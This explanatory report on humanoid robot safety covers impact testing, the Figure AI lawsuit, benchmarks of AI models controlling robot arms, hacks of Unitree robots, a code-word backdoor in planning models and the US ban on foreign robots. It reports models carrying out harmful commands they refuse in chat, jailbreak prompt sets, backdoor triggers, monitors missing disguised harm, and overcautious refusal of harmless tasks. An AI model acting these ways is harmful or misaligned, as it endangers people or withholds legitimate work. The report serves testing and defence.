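The robot therefore needs restrictions on how it handles sharp or hot objects near people. For example, it could carry knives only in a closed case, or move a hot pan only when nobody is within reach. Unlike a force limit, these rules depend on the robot recognising the object correctly.

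### Softer arms and how they fail

Engineers can measure a robot's blow safely by having it hit an instrument that gives way like part of a body. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) described a prototype that copies the stiffness of different body regions and records the collision force. A protocol in COVR's *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021) applies the same idea to grippers, which close on an instrument that measures force and pressure. A humanoid can strike in far more poses than anyone can test, so engineers have to look for the worst cases, including straight-arm thrusts and gaps between the arm and the body.

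Torque limits cap how hard a motor can push, so they help most against clamping. Engineers can test them by making the arm press on a force gauge until it stalls, but the result depends on where they place the gauge. A shoulder limited to 50 newton-metres pushes with 100 N at half a metre from the joint but with 500 N at 10 cm, so a child's hand caught near the robot's armpit could be in danger even if the robot's hand passes the test. A torque limit also does little to soften the first impact, because a moving arm already has kinetic energy when it hits.

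Compliant joints have a spring between the motor and the arm. Without the spring, a person struck by the arm also has to stop the motor's rotor, and a 100:1 gearbox makes the rotor's inertia 10,000 times greater at the joint. The spring delays the rotor's part of the blow, but the arm's own mass still hits at once. A spring can also compress fully and become rigid, or release stored energy and fling the arm faster than the motor could drive it. Tests should therefore include blows with the spring fully compressed and the sudden release of an arm that has been stuck.

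Software can make a stiff arm behave as if it were softer or lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that lowers the arm's apparent mass so that it can move faster within the limits, and they report good results in simulation. But a controller can affect the peak force only if it reacts before the peak, which in the contact model comes about 21 milliseconds after a 5 kg arm touches a chest and about 6 milliseconds after it touches a forehead.

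Other controllers cap the robot's energy before any contact happens. One type, called an energy tank, gives the motors a fixed energy budget and cuts back their commands when it runs out. Zanella and colleagues warn that a large budget offers little protection, and that a robot can stay within a safe total and still release its energy too abruptly. They also argue that "passivity", a mathematical guarantee that a robot cannot generate unlimited energy, is not the same as safety, contrary to a common belief.

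Padding works without electronics and helps most when the robot hits a hard part of a person's body. In the model, a pad with a stiffness of 15 N/mm raises the speed limit for a free blow to the forehead by the 5 kg arm from 0.22 to 0.73 m/s, with the pad and the skull acting as two springs in series. The pad must compress by almost 9 mm at that speed. A pad too thin to compress that far would bottom out, and the rest of the blow would be nearly as hard as without padding. Foam also wears out and may stiffen in the cold, so engineers should test old, cold pads as well as new ones. Padding on the arm doesn't protect a person struck by an object the robot is holding.

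Tactile skin detects contact so that the robot can stop or back away. Figure AI's current humanoid, the Figure 03, has foam-padded limbs and tactile sensors that respond to a force of about three grams, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*. This is several thousand times more sensitive than the force limits require. Reaction time matters more than sensitivity, and so does coverage, because a fingertip sensor cannot detect the elbow hitting a child.

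Skin that senses people before contact gives the robot more time to react. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes the Italian company's Gene.01, which has independent safety controls and full-body skin that detects proximity, force, pressure and temperature. The combination is promising, but the first tests in a working shipyard are planned for early 2027. The testers should touch every part of the skin, including the joints, and disconnect some patches to see whether the robot detects the fault. If a dead patch registers as "no contact" and the robot moves faster as a result, the skin makes it more dangerous than having no skin at all.

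### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The best-known claim about how hard a humanoid can hit comes from a lawsuit against Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives about its robots.

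Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes Gruendel's complaint. He alleges that in July 2025 he ran impact tests in which a Figure 02, the model before the padded Figure 03, moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

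The alleged multiple is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold Gruendel used. Twenty times the sustained limit for the forehead would be 2,600 N, while twenty times the brief limit for the chest would be 5,600 N. The claim is physically plausible. In the contact model, a 5 kg arm moving at about 4.4 m/s would hit a forehead with 2,600 N, although the model is unreliable so far above the forces it was made for. A test at full speed also doesn't show how hard the robot would hit with working speed limits.

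Gruendel also alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots when he arrived in autumn 2024. Executives approved a safety roadmap that he wrote, but Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports his claim that in the month Figure closed a large funding round, it "gutted" the plan he had presented to two prospective investors. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), he also alleges that Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

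Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, weeks after giving him a raise and a favourable review. He says the company cited a "change in business direction". A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that he was "terminated for poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". No trial had tested any of the claims by 6 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

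A verdict might not establish how hard the robot hits. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the case rests on California's protections for employees who report what they reasonably believe to be violations of the law. One of these laws presumes retaliation if a company dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, but the company can rebut that presumption. Gruendel could therefore win without proving his force figures were right, and Figure could win by showing it had another reason to dismiss him.

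Figure could answer the safety question sooner by letting an independent laboratory measure the Figure 03 and publish the results. The laboratory would need to report the peak force and pressure for each body region, along with the robot's pose, speed and load. It should repeat the tests with the software limits switched off, since those limits might fail in someone's home.

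## Testing the AI that decides what the robot does

A robot arm can stay within every force limit and still hand a customer the wrong tablets. Whether it does depends on the robot foundation model that chooses its actions, and engineers cannot test such a model the way they test a motor or a spring.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Some systems divide the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, in which a reasoning model monitors the room, breaks the job into steps and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model then turns each step into motor commands. In one example, someone told Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can and carried it to the shelf.

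The vision-language-action model converts the camera image and the words into long lists of numbers. It combines these with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to produce another list that sets the next short stretch of movement. The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights, which nobody writes by hand, until the model's output resembles a set of examples. For Gemini Robotics 2, the examples came from teleoperation, videos and simulation, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*.

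Testers have to judge a foundation model from a sample of its behaviour, because they cannot check it line by line or try every possible camera image. In a fixed program, an engineer can find the line that limits an arm to 0.4 m/s and check that no other line overrides it. Anything that stops a foundation model from giving hot coffee to a child is spread across its weights, and retraining it to fold towels better may change how it handles cups.

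Some developers let a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude command a robot arm directly. Most of the 2026 tests of harmful behaviour used this setup, with the arm fixed to a table.

### Doing the job, noticing danger and refusing harm

A care-home robot that runs baths has to fill the tub without flooding the room. It also has to notice when the water is scalding, even if nobody mentioned the temperature, and refuse an order to put a resident in it. These abilities need separate tests because a good score on one can hide a bad score on another. A clumsy robot may look safe because it fails at the harmful tasks it attempts.

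A robot can also avoid harm by doing very little. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial robot-control service called the Dream API in 39 simulated runs. The service caused no harm, but it safely did what the test required in only 28% of the runs. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it would not carry out a harmless instruction to place a plate.

### How often the robot gets the job right

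In November 2026 DeepMind published results from a pilot in two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 robots running the newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 took metal brackets from bins and placed them on trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). If that figure counts individual brackets, the robots failed on about 40 in every 1,000. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult.

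Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that gets 99% of its movements right would still make 100 errors in 10,000 daily movements, which they say could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. If one error in 1,000 could injure someone, a single robot would make a dangerous error every ten days on average, and 1,000 robots would make 100 a day. Testers should therefore count dangerous errors separately, since a new version of the model could make fewer errors overall without making fewer dangerous ones.

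Errors also add up over a long task. If a job takes 20 movements and each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot completes all of them without an error only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). It can correct some errors if it notices them, but it doesn't notice them reliably. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) tested whether DeepMind's reasoning model could judge from video which fifth of a task the robot had reached. The model was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, but was still off by 0.96 seconds on average, and stopping a second late with a kettle of boiling water could scald someone.

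An overall success rate also doesn't show where the errors happen. Suppose the robot gets 99% of its 10,000 daily movements right, which leaves 100 errors. If 9,500 of those movements take place in familiar conditions, where it errs once in 1,000 movements, they account for about 10 of the errors. The other 90 or so fall in the 500 unfamiliar movements, so the robot gets nearly one in five of those wrong. Unfamiliar conditions might include a child grabbing the robot's arm or smoke in the kitchen, when an error is also more likely to hurt someone.

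Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that the Gemini Robotics model that runs on the robot's own computer has a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in its training. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that the testing company Robocurve found robots exceeded an accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests, and in 88% when researchers deliberately blurred the camera images. The article takes these figures from the British outlet Metro and doesn't define the threshold, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact numbers.

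Robots running the same model can also make the same error at the same time. If a drug company changes the colour of a box, every pharmacy robot in a fleet may misread it on the same morning. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so any calculation based on it is weaker when a thousand robots share a model.

Testing in the workplace exposes more of these conditions than laboratory testing can. Memmesheimer and colleagues moved their three service robots from controlled conditions to public operation in stages, and found problems at each site that a uniform set of measurements only partly captured. The Mercedes-Benz result is valuable for the same reason, but a trained factory worker beside a parts bin behaves much more predictably than a family in a kitchen.

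### Dangers that nobody mentioned

Robot safety research used to deal mostly with collisions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which introduced DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025, also calls for attention to "semantic safety", which depends on what objects and actions mean. For example, handing a child a hot drink is more dangerous than handing them a cold one.

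*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which tested this understanding without a robot. The researchers used AI to turn American hospital injury records into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and people supplied the correct answers. One record was about a three-year-old who had put a grandmother's pill in his mouth. Another 164 generated images came with a rule about the robot's limits, for example that it cannot lift more than 20 kg.

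In written scenarios, the leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging whether an action would make things better or worse was only 74%. On video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. When asked to point to objects that met the robot's limits, the models broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These models are now out of date, but the weaker results matter because a robot has to interpret video and choose actions.

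Gemini 2.5 Pro was also off by an average of about 0.75 seconds when it predicted the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. The humanoid in the Siemens test cell took up to about 1.2 seconds to stop, so a warning that came 0.75 seconds late could easily be useless.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that supervises a robot. According to DeepMind's *Evals*, the model must refuse tasks that break operating limits and trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It must also hold back tasks the robot is unlikely to manage, and ask a human when an instruction is unclear. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, objects that a good score would describe the model under test conditions but not certify a whole robot or its use at a particular site.

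Hansen and Xu report that the July model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Infobae reports that with Gemini Robotics 2.5, the robot safely completed 33% more tasks with obstacles nearby and 43% more with people nearby. These gains are hard to judge without the starting rates, because a 43% increase could mean a rise from 35% to 50% or from 65% to 93%.

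RoboRisk, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests what models do when they control a robot. It has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a real arm, and most of them contain a hidden or sudden danger. For example, a laptop lies between a cup and its coaster, or a cat jumps into the laundry basket as the arm is about to drop a dumbbell into it. With no added safeguards, four models caused harm in 9% to 61% of simulated runs. Five models controlled the real arm, and each caused harm in at least two of its 13 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

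Zhu and colleagues counted a run as harmful even if it only created a danger, such as a knife passing over someone's hand. They chose hazardous tasks, so the rates do not predict how often a robot would cause harm on an ordinary day. But they show that models which recognise most dangers in writing can miss similar ones while moving an arm.

Generated scenes could greatly expand such tests. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) argues that a video-generating model can stand in for the real world in every kind of test of a robot's behaviour. The model could show the robot thousands of unusual kitchens at no risk to anyone. However, Jindal and colleagues had to discard generated videos that broke the laws of physics, so anyone using this method should repeat a sample of the tests on a real robot.

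### Orders to do harm

PsyPost's *LLM powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* describes a study by Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London that gave language models written commands for a robot and asked them to rate how acceptable and feasible each one was. The researchers based the harmful commands on documented cases of abuse involving technology. Lindahl (2025) reports that every model failed and that the models overwhelmingly approved removing a wheelchair, crutch or cane from its user. The study used no physical robot, so it tested the models' judgement, not their actions.

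In September 2026 Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled a pair of real robot arms. Each model made 20 attempts at each of five harmful tasks, which included stabbing a baby doll, putting a screwdriver in a toaster and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of its 100 trials and refused two. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 and refused 20, all on the doll task, which was the only one that named a violent act. MolmoAct2, a robot model from the research institute Ai2, completed six. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that MolmoAct2 has no way to refuse in words and that each task had only one wording.

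The models might not have recognised the objects. A larger RoboHarm study, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), tested this by giving seven models the same harmful requests in different settings. The models refused 73% of requests in text, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot, even when the researchers told them what the objects were. On the real robot, six models that directed the position of its hands refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. A maker therefore cannot use a chatbot's refusals as evidence of how a robot running the same model will behave.

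The software connecting the model to the robot may explain part of the gap. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) examined one widely used control program and found that its safety checks only limit speed and keep the arm inside its workspace. The model can give up on an impossible goal, but the program doesn't prompt it to consider whether it should pursue the goal at all. GPT-6 Astra refused none of 15 harmful trials in this program and completed the harm in four. When the researchers asked the model, before the first movement, whether it would carry out the instruction, its answers would have stopped all 15 without blocking any harmless instruction. This result is promising, but the trials covered only three household tasks.

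Harm is harder to catch when an order only implies it. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) kept the action, objects and scene the same and changed only the stated purpose. In a pharmacy, a comparable pair of orders might be to fetch sleeping tablets for a customer and to fetch them to slip into someone's drink. Separate AI monitors caught mostly blunt requests, and as many as 95% of harmful runs ended with the task done and no warning. A simple statistical test on the models' internal numbers could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly before robot training, but did much worse afterwards. Training a model to move a robot may therefore weaken some of the caution it learned from text.

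DeepMind reports much better results for disguised requests. It released Gemini Robotics 2.5 together with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick a robot into dangerous actions. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the model that supervises the robot, resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for its predecessor. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and says there were 1,500 prompts. Neither article explains the discrepancy. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, but an attacker needs only one prompt to work, and about 8 to 18 of the 1,500 still would.

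The high score also covers a narrow kind of danger. Without added safeguards, the same Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 9% of RoboRisk's simulated runs and in 2 of 13 runs on the real robot arm. In one of those runs it kept moving a knife above a hand that had entered the target basket, although nobody had tried to trick it.

### A separate system that can overrule the AI

The usual remedy is a second, simpler system that watches the robot and can stop it, whatever the foundation model decides. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* warns that language models should not be the only systems controlling a robot. At its simplest, the second system compares a few measurements with fixed limits. Engineers can check all of a system this simple and give it a performance level.

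The table applies such a system to a robot that works in a pharmacy and a care home.

| What the AI does | What the simple system can measure | Does it step in? |
|---|---|---|
| Swings the arm too fast near a customer | Joint speeds | Yes |
| Keeps working as a child comes within reach | Distance to the nearest person | Yes, if its sensor detects the child |
| Freezes in the middle of a task | A regular signal that stops arriving | Yes |
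| Carries hot soup past a resident | Speed and distance | Only if the robot is too fast or too close |
| Fills a bath with scalding water | Nothing unusual, unless the tap has a temperature sensor | No |
| Gently hands over the wrong tablets | Nothing unusual | No |

Nvidia, which makes the chips in many robots, announced a more ambitious safety system in 2026. It runs on the company's Blackwell chips, interprets sensor data about possible hazards, and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, a senior director for robotics at Nvidia, said the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to exchange information often and in detail, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. A system that interprets more of the scene could let the robot keep working near people instead of stopping whenever someone walks past.

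The more the safety system has to interpret, the harder it is to check completely, and the closer it comes to having the same weaknesses as the AI it supervises. Frequent communication between the two systems also means that a fault in one can affect the other. Before relying on this design, a buyer should ask whether the safety system still works when the main AI crashes, floods it with data or sends it a false description of the room. On a legged robot, a protective stop also needs a working balance controller.

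In simulation, Zhu and colleagues saw Gemini 4 Argon drop more than one pill into the cup when the user was allowed only one. Speed and distance would not have revealed this error. Engineers can sometimes turn the meaning of an action into something simple to measure. A barcode reader can compare a box of tablets with the prescription and keep a drawer locked if they don't match. A thermostatic valve can keep bath water below a scalding temperature no matter what the robot does. But each device deals with only one hazard that somebody thought of in advance.

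Zhu and colleagues tried a more general approach, using a second AI to review the first. Their system, LEASH, has three checkpoints. The first reviews the instruction, the second reviews each proposed action, and the third reviews moments that may be irreversible, when the gripper opens or pours. At each checkpoint, a fast AI model uses the camera images to score how safe the next step is. If the score is too low, the robot doesn't take it. LEASH also gives the planning model and the checkpoints the same written safety rules.

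| Model controlling the arm | Harmful runs in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harmful runs on the real arm, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% → 0% | 2 → 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% → 1% | 5 → 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% → 6% | 2 → 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 → 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% → 13% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 → 5 of 13 |

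LEASH made every model safer and added less than 2% to task time for the two models the team timed. Four models caused no harm on the real arm, but 13 runs without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. Each of these models handled 11 of the 13 tasks successfully, but none completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. They often declined or never began these two tasks on the real robot, although the two GPT models rarely declined similar tasks in simulation. Not doing the tasks was safe, but it would make the robot much less useful around people.

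An AI reviewer can also make the same mistake as the AI it reviews. Google DeepMind compares its layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Stacking the slices works only if their holes are in different places. If two layers each miss one danger in 100 and their errors are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. If both fail because the same camera is dirty, they may still miss nearly one in 100. A thermostatic valve is a valuable extra layer because it doesn't use the camera.

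### Whether better models will be enough

Optimists can point to the models' rapid improvement. Gemini 4 Argon's predecessor fell for 22 to 36 times as many disguised requests as Argon did, depending on which of the two published sets of figures is used. In RoboRisk's simulation, GPT-6 Astra caused harm about a fifth as often as the weaker GPT-6 Luna. The models already seem to have much of the necessary common sense, since GPT-6 Astra rejected all 15 harmful instructions when the researchers asked about them first. If the remaining problem is mostly getting the models to apply that judgement while the robot moves, better training and a few added questions could solve much of it.

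Daniele Pucci, the chief executive of Generative Bionics, told Robotics & Automation News that being "clever on average" is not the same as being safe in the worst case. This view suits his company, which plans to sell a humanoid with independent safety controls, but the RoboHarm results support it. A more capable robot is more dangerous when its judgement fails, and in the first RoboHarm test the most capable of the three models, GPT-6 Astra, also completed the most harmful tasks.

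Speed is another obstacle. Jindal and colleagues found that models gave safer answers when they had more time to reason, and that smaller, faster models generally did worse. But a robot about to hit someone has only a fraction of a second to react. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so its commands arrive with a delay. A robot that depends on it also needs a safe way to behave when the connection drops.

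The models will probably make far fewer mistakes, as optimists expect, preventing injuries that no simple safety system could. But benchmark scores cannot yet show that the remaining mistakes are rare or mild enough. Ordinary tests are also poor at finding behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a model, or that a model shows only when it does not detect that it is being tested.

A maker can make a stronger case that a robot is safe when a simpler device limits how bad the consequences of the AI's mistakes can be. In a pharmacy, the AI could choose how to reach for a box while a barcode reader stops the wrong box from leaving the counter. A home has far too many hazards to give each one its own device, so safety there depends much more on the AI's judgement, for which the evidence is weakest.

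## Hacking, remote access and deliberate misuse

A speed limit or a barcode check protects people only while nobody tampers with it. People in Hexagon's survey worried about hacking that puts data and systems at risk, but someone who hacks a humanoid also gains control of its arms and legs.

### Why a security flaw is also a physical danger

One onboard computer controls the Unitree G1's camera, speakers and motors, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). In 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found a way to take full control of that computer without plugging in a cable. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his warning that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks. The stop in the Siemens test cell might not work against such an intruder, because a program on the G1's own computer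 carries it out.

Even a crude attack could injure someone. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the security researcher Andreas Makris mentions rebooting the robot as a simple example of what an attacker could do. A standing humanoid would probably fall during a reboot, because its balance controller would stop running.

Performance levels don't cover hacking, because nobody can calculate how often an attacker will succeed. A stop function with the strictest rating can still be useless if someone alters the software it depends on.

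### Fifty thousand robots with the same flaw

Mass production makes the problem larger because identical robots share the same flaws. Suppose 50,000 robots work near people, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of a dangerous failure from a worn part. On average, one robot would fail this way every two days. Now suppose that no parts wear out, but all the robots share a security flaw, and each day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone uses it to take over all 50,000 at once.

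| | Worn parts | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Robots affected per year, on average | About 180 | About 180 |
| Chance that ten or more are affected on a given day | About 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Robots affected on the worst plausible day | A handful | 50,000 |

Both risks have the same average, so a regulator who looked only at yearly totals would treat them alike. Worn parts would cause a failure about every two days, and the maker could trace the cause. The fleet would probably run for decades without an incident from the shared flaw, but a single attack would affect every robot at once.

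A clean record is also much weaker evidence about the shared flaw than about worn parts. A year without a failure provides more than 18 million robot-days of evidence about worn parts, since each robot can fail separately, but only 365 fleet-days of evidence about the flaw. By the rule of three, the daily chance of takeover could still be as high as 0.8%. Even this estimate assumes that attacks come at random, but an attacker can choose the day.

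Real fleets are less uniform than this, because some robots run older software and others are switched off. But a few makers supply most humanoids. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 shipped in 2025, according to Omdia figures reported by SecurityWeek, so a flaw in all of either company's models could affect about a third of that year's robots.

### What researchers have broken into

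On 20 September 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a set of flaws in Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 robot dogs. The flaws let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) points out that every G1 used the same encryption keys. Once those keys were public, they protected none of the robots.

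Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could infect its neighbours without anyone's help, although the example they published only rebooted a robot. In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed new flaws in the G1. Хакер reports that he reproduced them on four robots and showed that one hijacked G1 could attack another nearby. He tested this attack on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a warehouse.

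Other researchers have shown that a hijacked robot could injure a person. heise's *39C3* describes a talk in December 2025 by a team that included the Chinese security company Darknavy. The team took over a G1 by radio and, in a separate demonstration, altered the software so that the robot punched a test dummy when it heard a code word. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* describes another test, in which researchers hijacked a humanoid by talking to it. That robot passed the attack to a second one with no network connection, so keeping a robot off the internet is only partial protection. A robot then struck a mannequin on command.

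Unitree's response to reports of security flaws has improved. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped answering them in July. After they published, it said it had completed most of the fixes. With Laflamme, it closed a flaw in its cloud service within about two months and paid a $5,000 reward. But Хакер reports that Unitree had not said whether the firmware available to customers contained the other fixes. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the company has not consistently carried security improvements from one generation of robots to the next.

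This record doesn't show that other humanoids are safer. Researchers study Unitree's robots partly because they are affordable and easy to buy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security design, flaws aside, the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company and benefits from concern about robots being hacked, but other teams have confirmed that the G1 is vulnerable.

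The present danger to the public is probably small, because few homes have a humanoid yet and most of these attacks require the attacker to be nearby. As of 4 December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) judged the practical risk to most British households small, although some of the robot flaws it listed had no fix.

### A backdoor in the AI

An attacker can also plant harmful behaviour in a robot's AI before the owner switches it on. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tested such a backdoor in *MuTRAP*, which the Binghamton University team presented at the robotics conference IROS in October 2026. They used seven language models that turn an instruction into a list of steps, such as finding an apple, placing it on a board and cutting it. The researchers tampered only with a small add-on that adapts the models to household tasks, leaving the models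 themselves unchanged.

When an instruction contained a secret code word, the models produced the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without a code word, they behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time. In a simulated home, models with this backdoor completed ordinary tasks about as often as models without it.

The study's robot was an industrial arm on a wheeled Segway base, not a humanoid, and it used a toy knife on a toy hand in a single demonstration. The percentages count written plans, not physical attacks. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) attributes the near-100% success rate to "various robot models", but these were language models much smaller than today's best. The attacker also needs access to the training data or the training process, and someone has to get the code word into an instruction.

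The result still matters for testing, because a maker could run thousands of ordinary trials without ever using the code word. Trying random words might reveal some backdoors. When the researchers planted 20 code words, other words set off the harmful plan up to 1.6% of the time. At that rate, trying about 190 random words would give a tester a 95% chance of setting it off. The test takes little enough effort to be worth running, but passing it would not rule out a better-hidden backdoor.

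Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *TrustVLA* that a small visual trigger, rather than a word, can redirect a poisoned vision-language-action model that otherwise behaves normally, and that users cannot audit how such models reach their robots. The Binghamton team has developed a defence called PROTEA, which checks each planned step against the steps before it. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. One of the researchers calls PROTEA "fairly accurate" at spotting dangerous plans, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.

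### Who can see into the home

In early 2026 a software engineer accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries. Fortune (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his new DJI Romo with a game controller, but DJI's servers treated him as the owner of all of them. He could view live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI fixed it, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026).

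Azdoufal could get into the vacuums without hacking each one because the flaw was in the central service that checked who owned which robot. Laflamme found a similar flaw in Unitree's cloud, which gave out a robot's access key without checking that the account belonged to the robot's owner. An attacker can use such a flaw to film a family through a vacuum cleaner, and could use it to make a humanoid open the front door as well.

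Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found a certain web service could see where Unitree's Go1 robot dogs were and watch their live cameras without logging in.

A robot can send data to outsiders without being hacked. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without notifying the operator, which they argue violates EU data protection law. A household cannot agree to a transfer it doesn't know about, so an assessor should record the robot's network traffic rather than rely on the maker's privacy policy.

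A remote operator who helps a robot fold laundry in a bedroom also sees the bedroom. The household should have to approve each session, and a light should show when the camera is on and someone may be watching. Wiring the light to the camera's power supply would prevent software from turning it off while the camera is running. Operators' accounts also need protection. If each of 200 operators could connect to any home at any time, an attacker would need only one of their passwords to reach the whole fleet. Limiting operators to homes that have just asked for help would greatly reduce what an attacker could do with a stolen password.

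### The American ban on new foreign models

On 28 July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The reasons came from a group of government agencies convened by the White House, which said that foreign-made robots create weaknesses in the supply chain and that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans. According to the National Law Review, the agencies cited the break-in to thousands of home robots, the UniPwn flaws and the backdoor in a robot dog.

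The definition covers far more than humanoids. To qualify, a machine must move over the ground, operate at a distance from its human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), counting its docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and control software that runs on the robot or remotely. Robot vacuums and lawnmowers count if they meet these conditions. The definition excludes fixed industrial robots, medical devices, drones and road vehicles that other rules cover.

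Whether a robot counts as "foreign-produced" depends on where it is built and where its parts come from, not on the company's nationality. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot is not on the list if its maker builds it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. The National Law Review gives 70%, but Sidley, a law firm, cites the regulation.

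| Barred | Still allowed |
|---|---|
| Importing, marketing or selling new foreign-produced models | Models that the FCC had already authorised |
| Most hardware changes to authorised models | Robots that people already own |
| | Purchases and use by the federal government |
| | Models that the Department of War approves individually |
| | Imports for testing and development, up to 4,000 units per model |

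The last exemption is large, since 4,000 units of a single model would be nearly three-quarters of the humanoids Unitree said it delivered worldwide in 2025. The FCC has proposed reducing the limit to 40.

### Whether the ban makes robots safer

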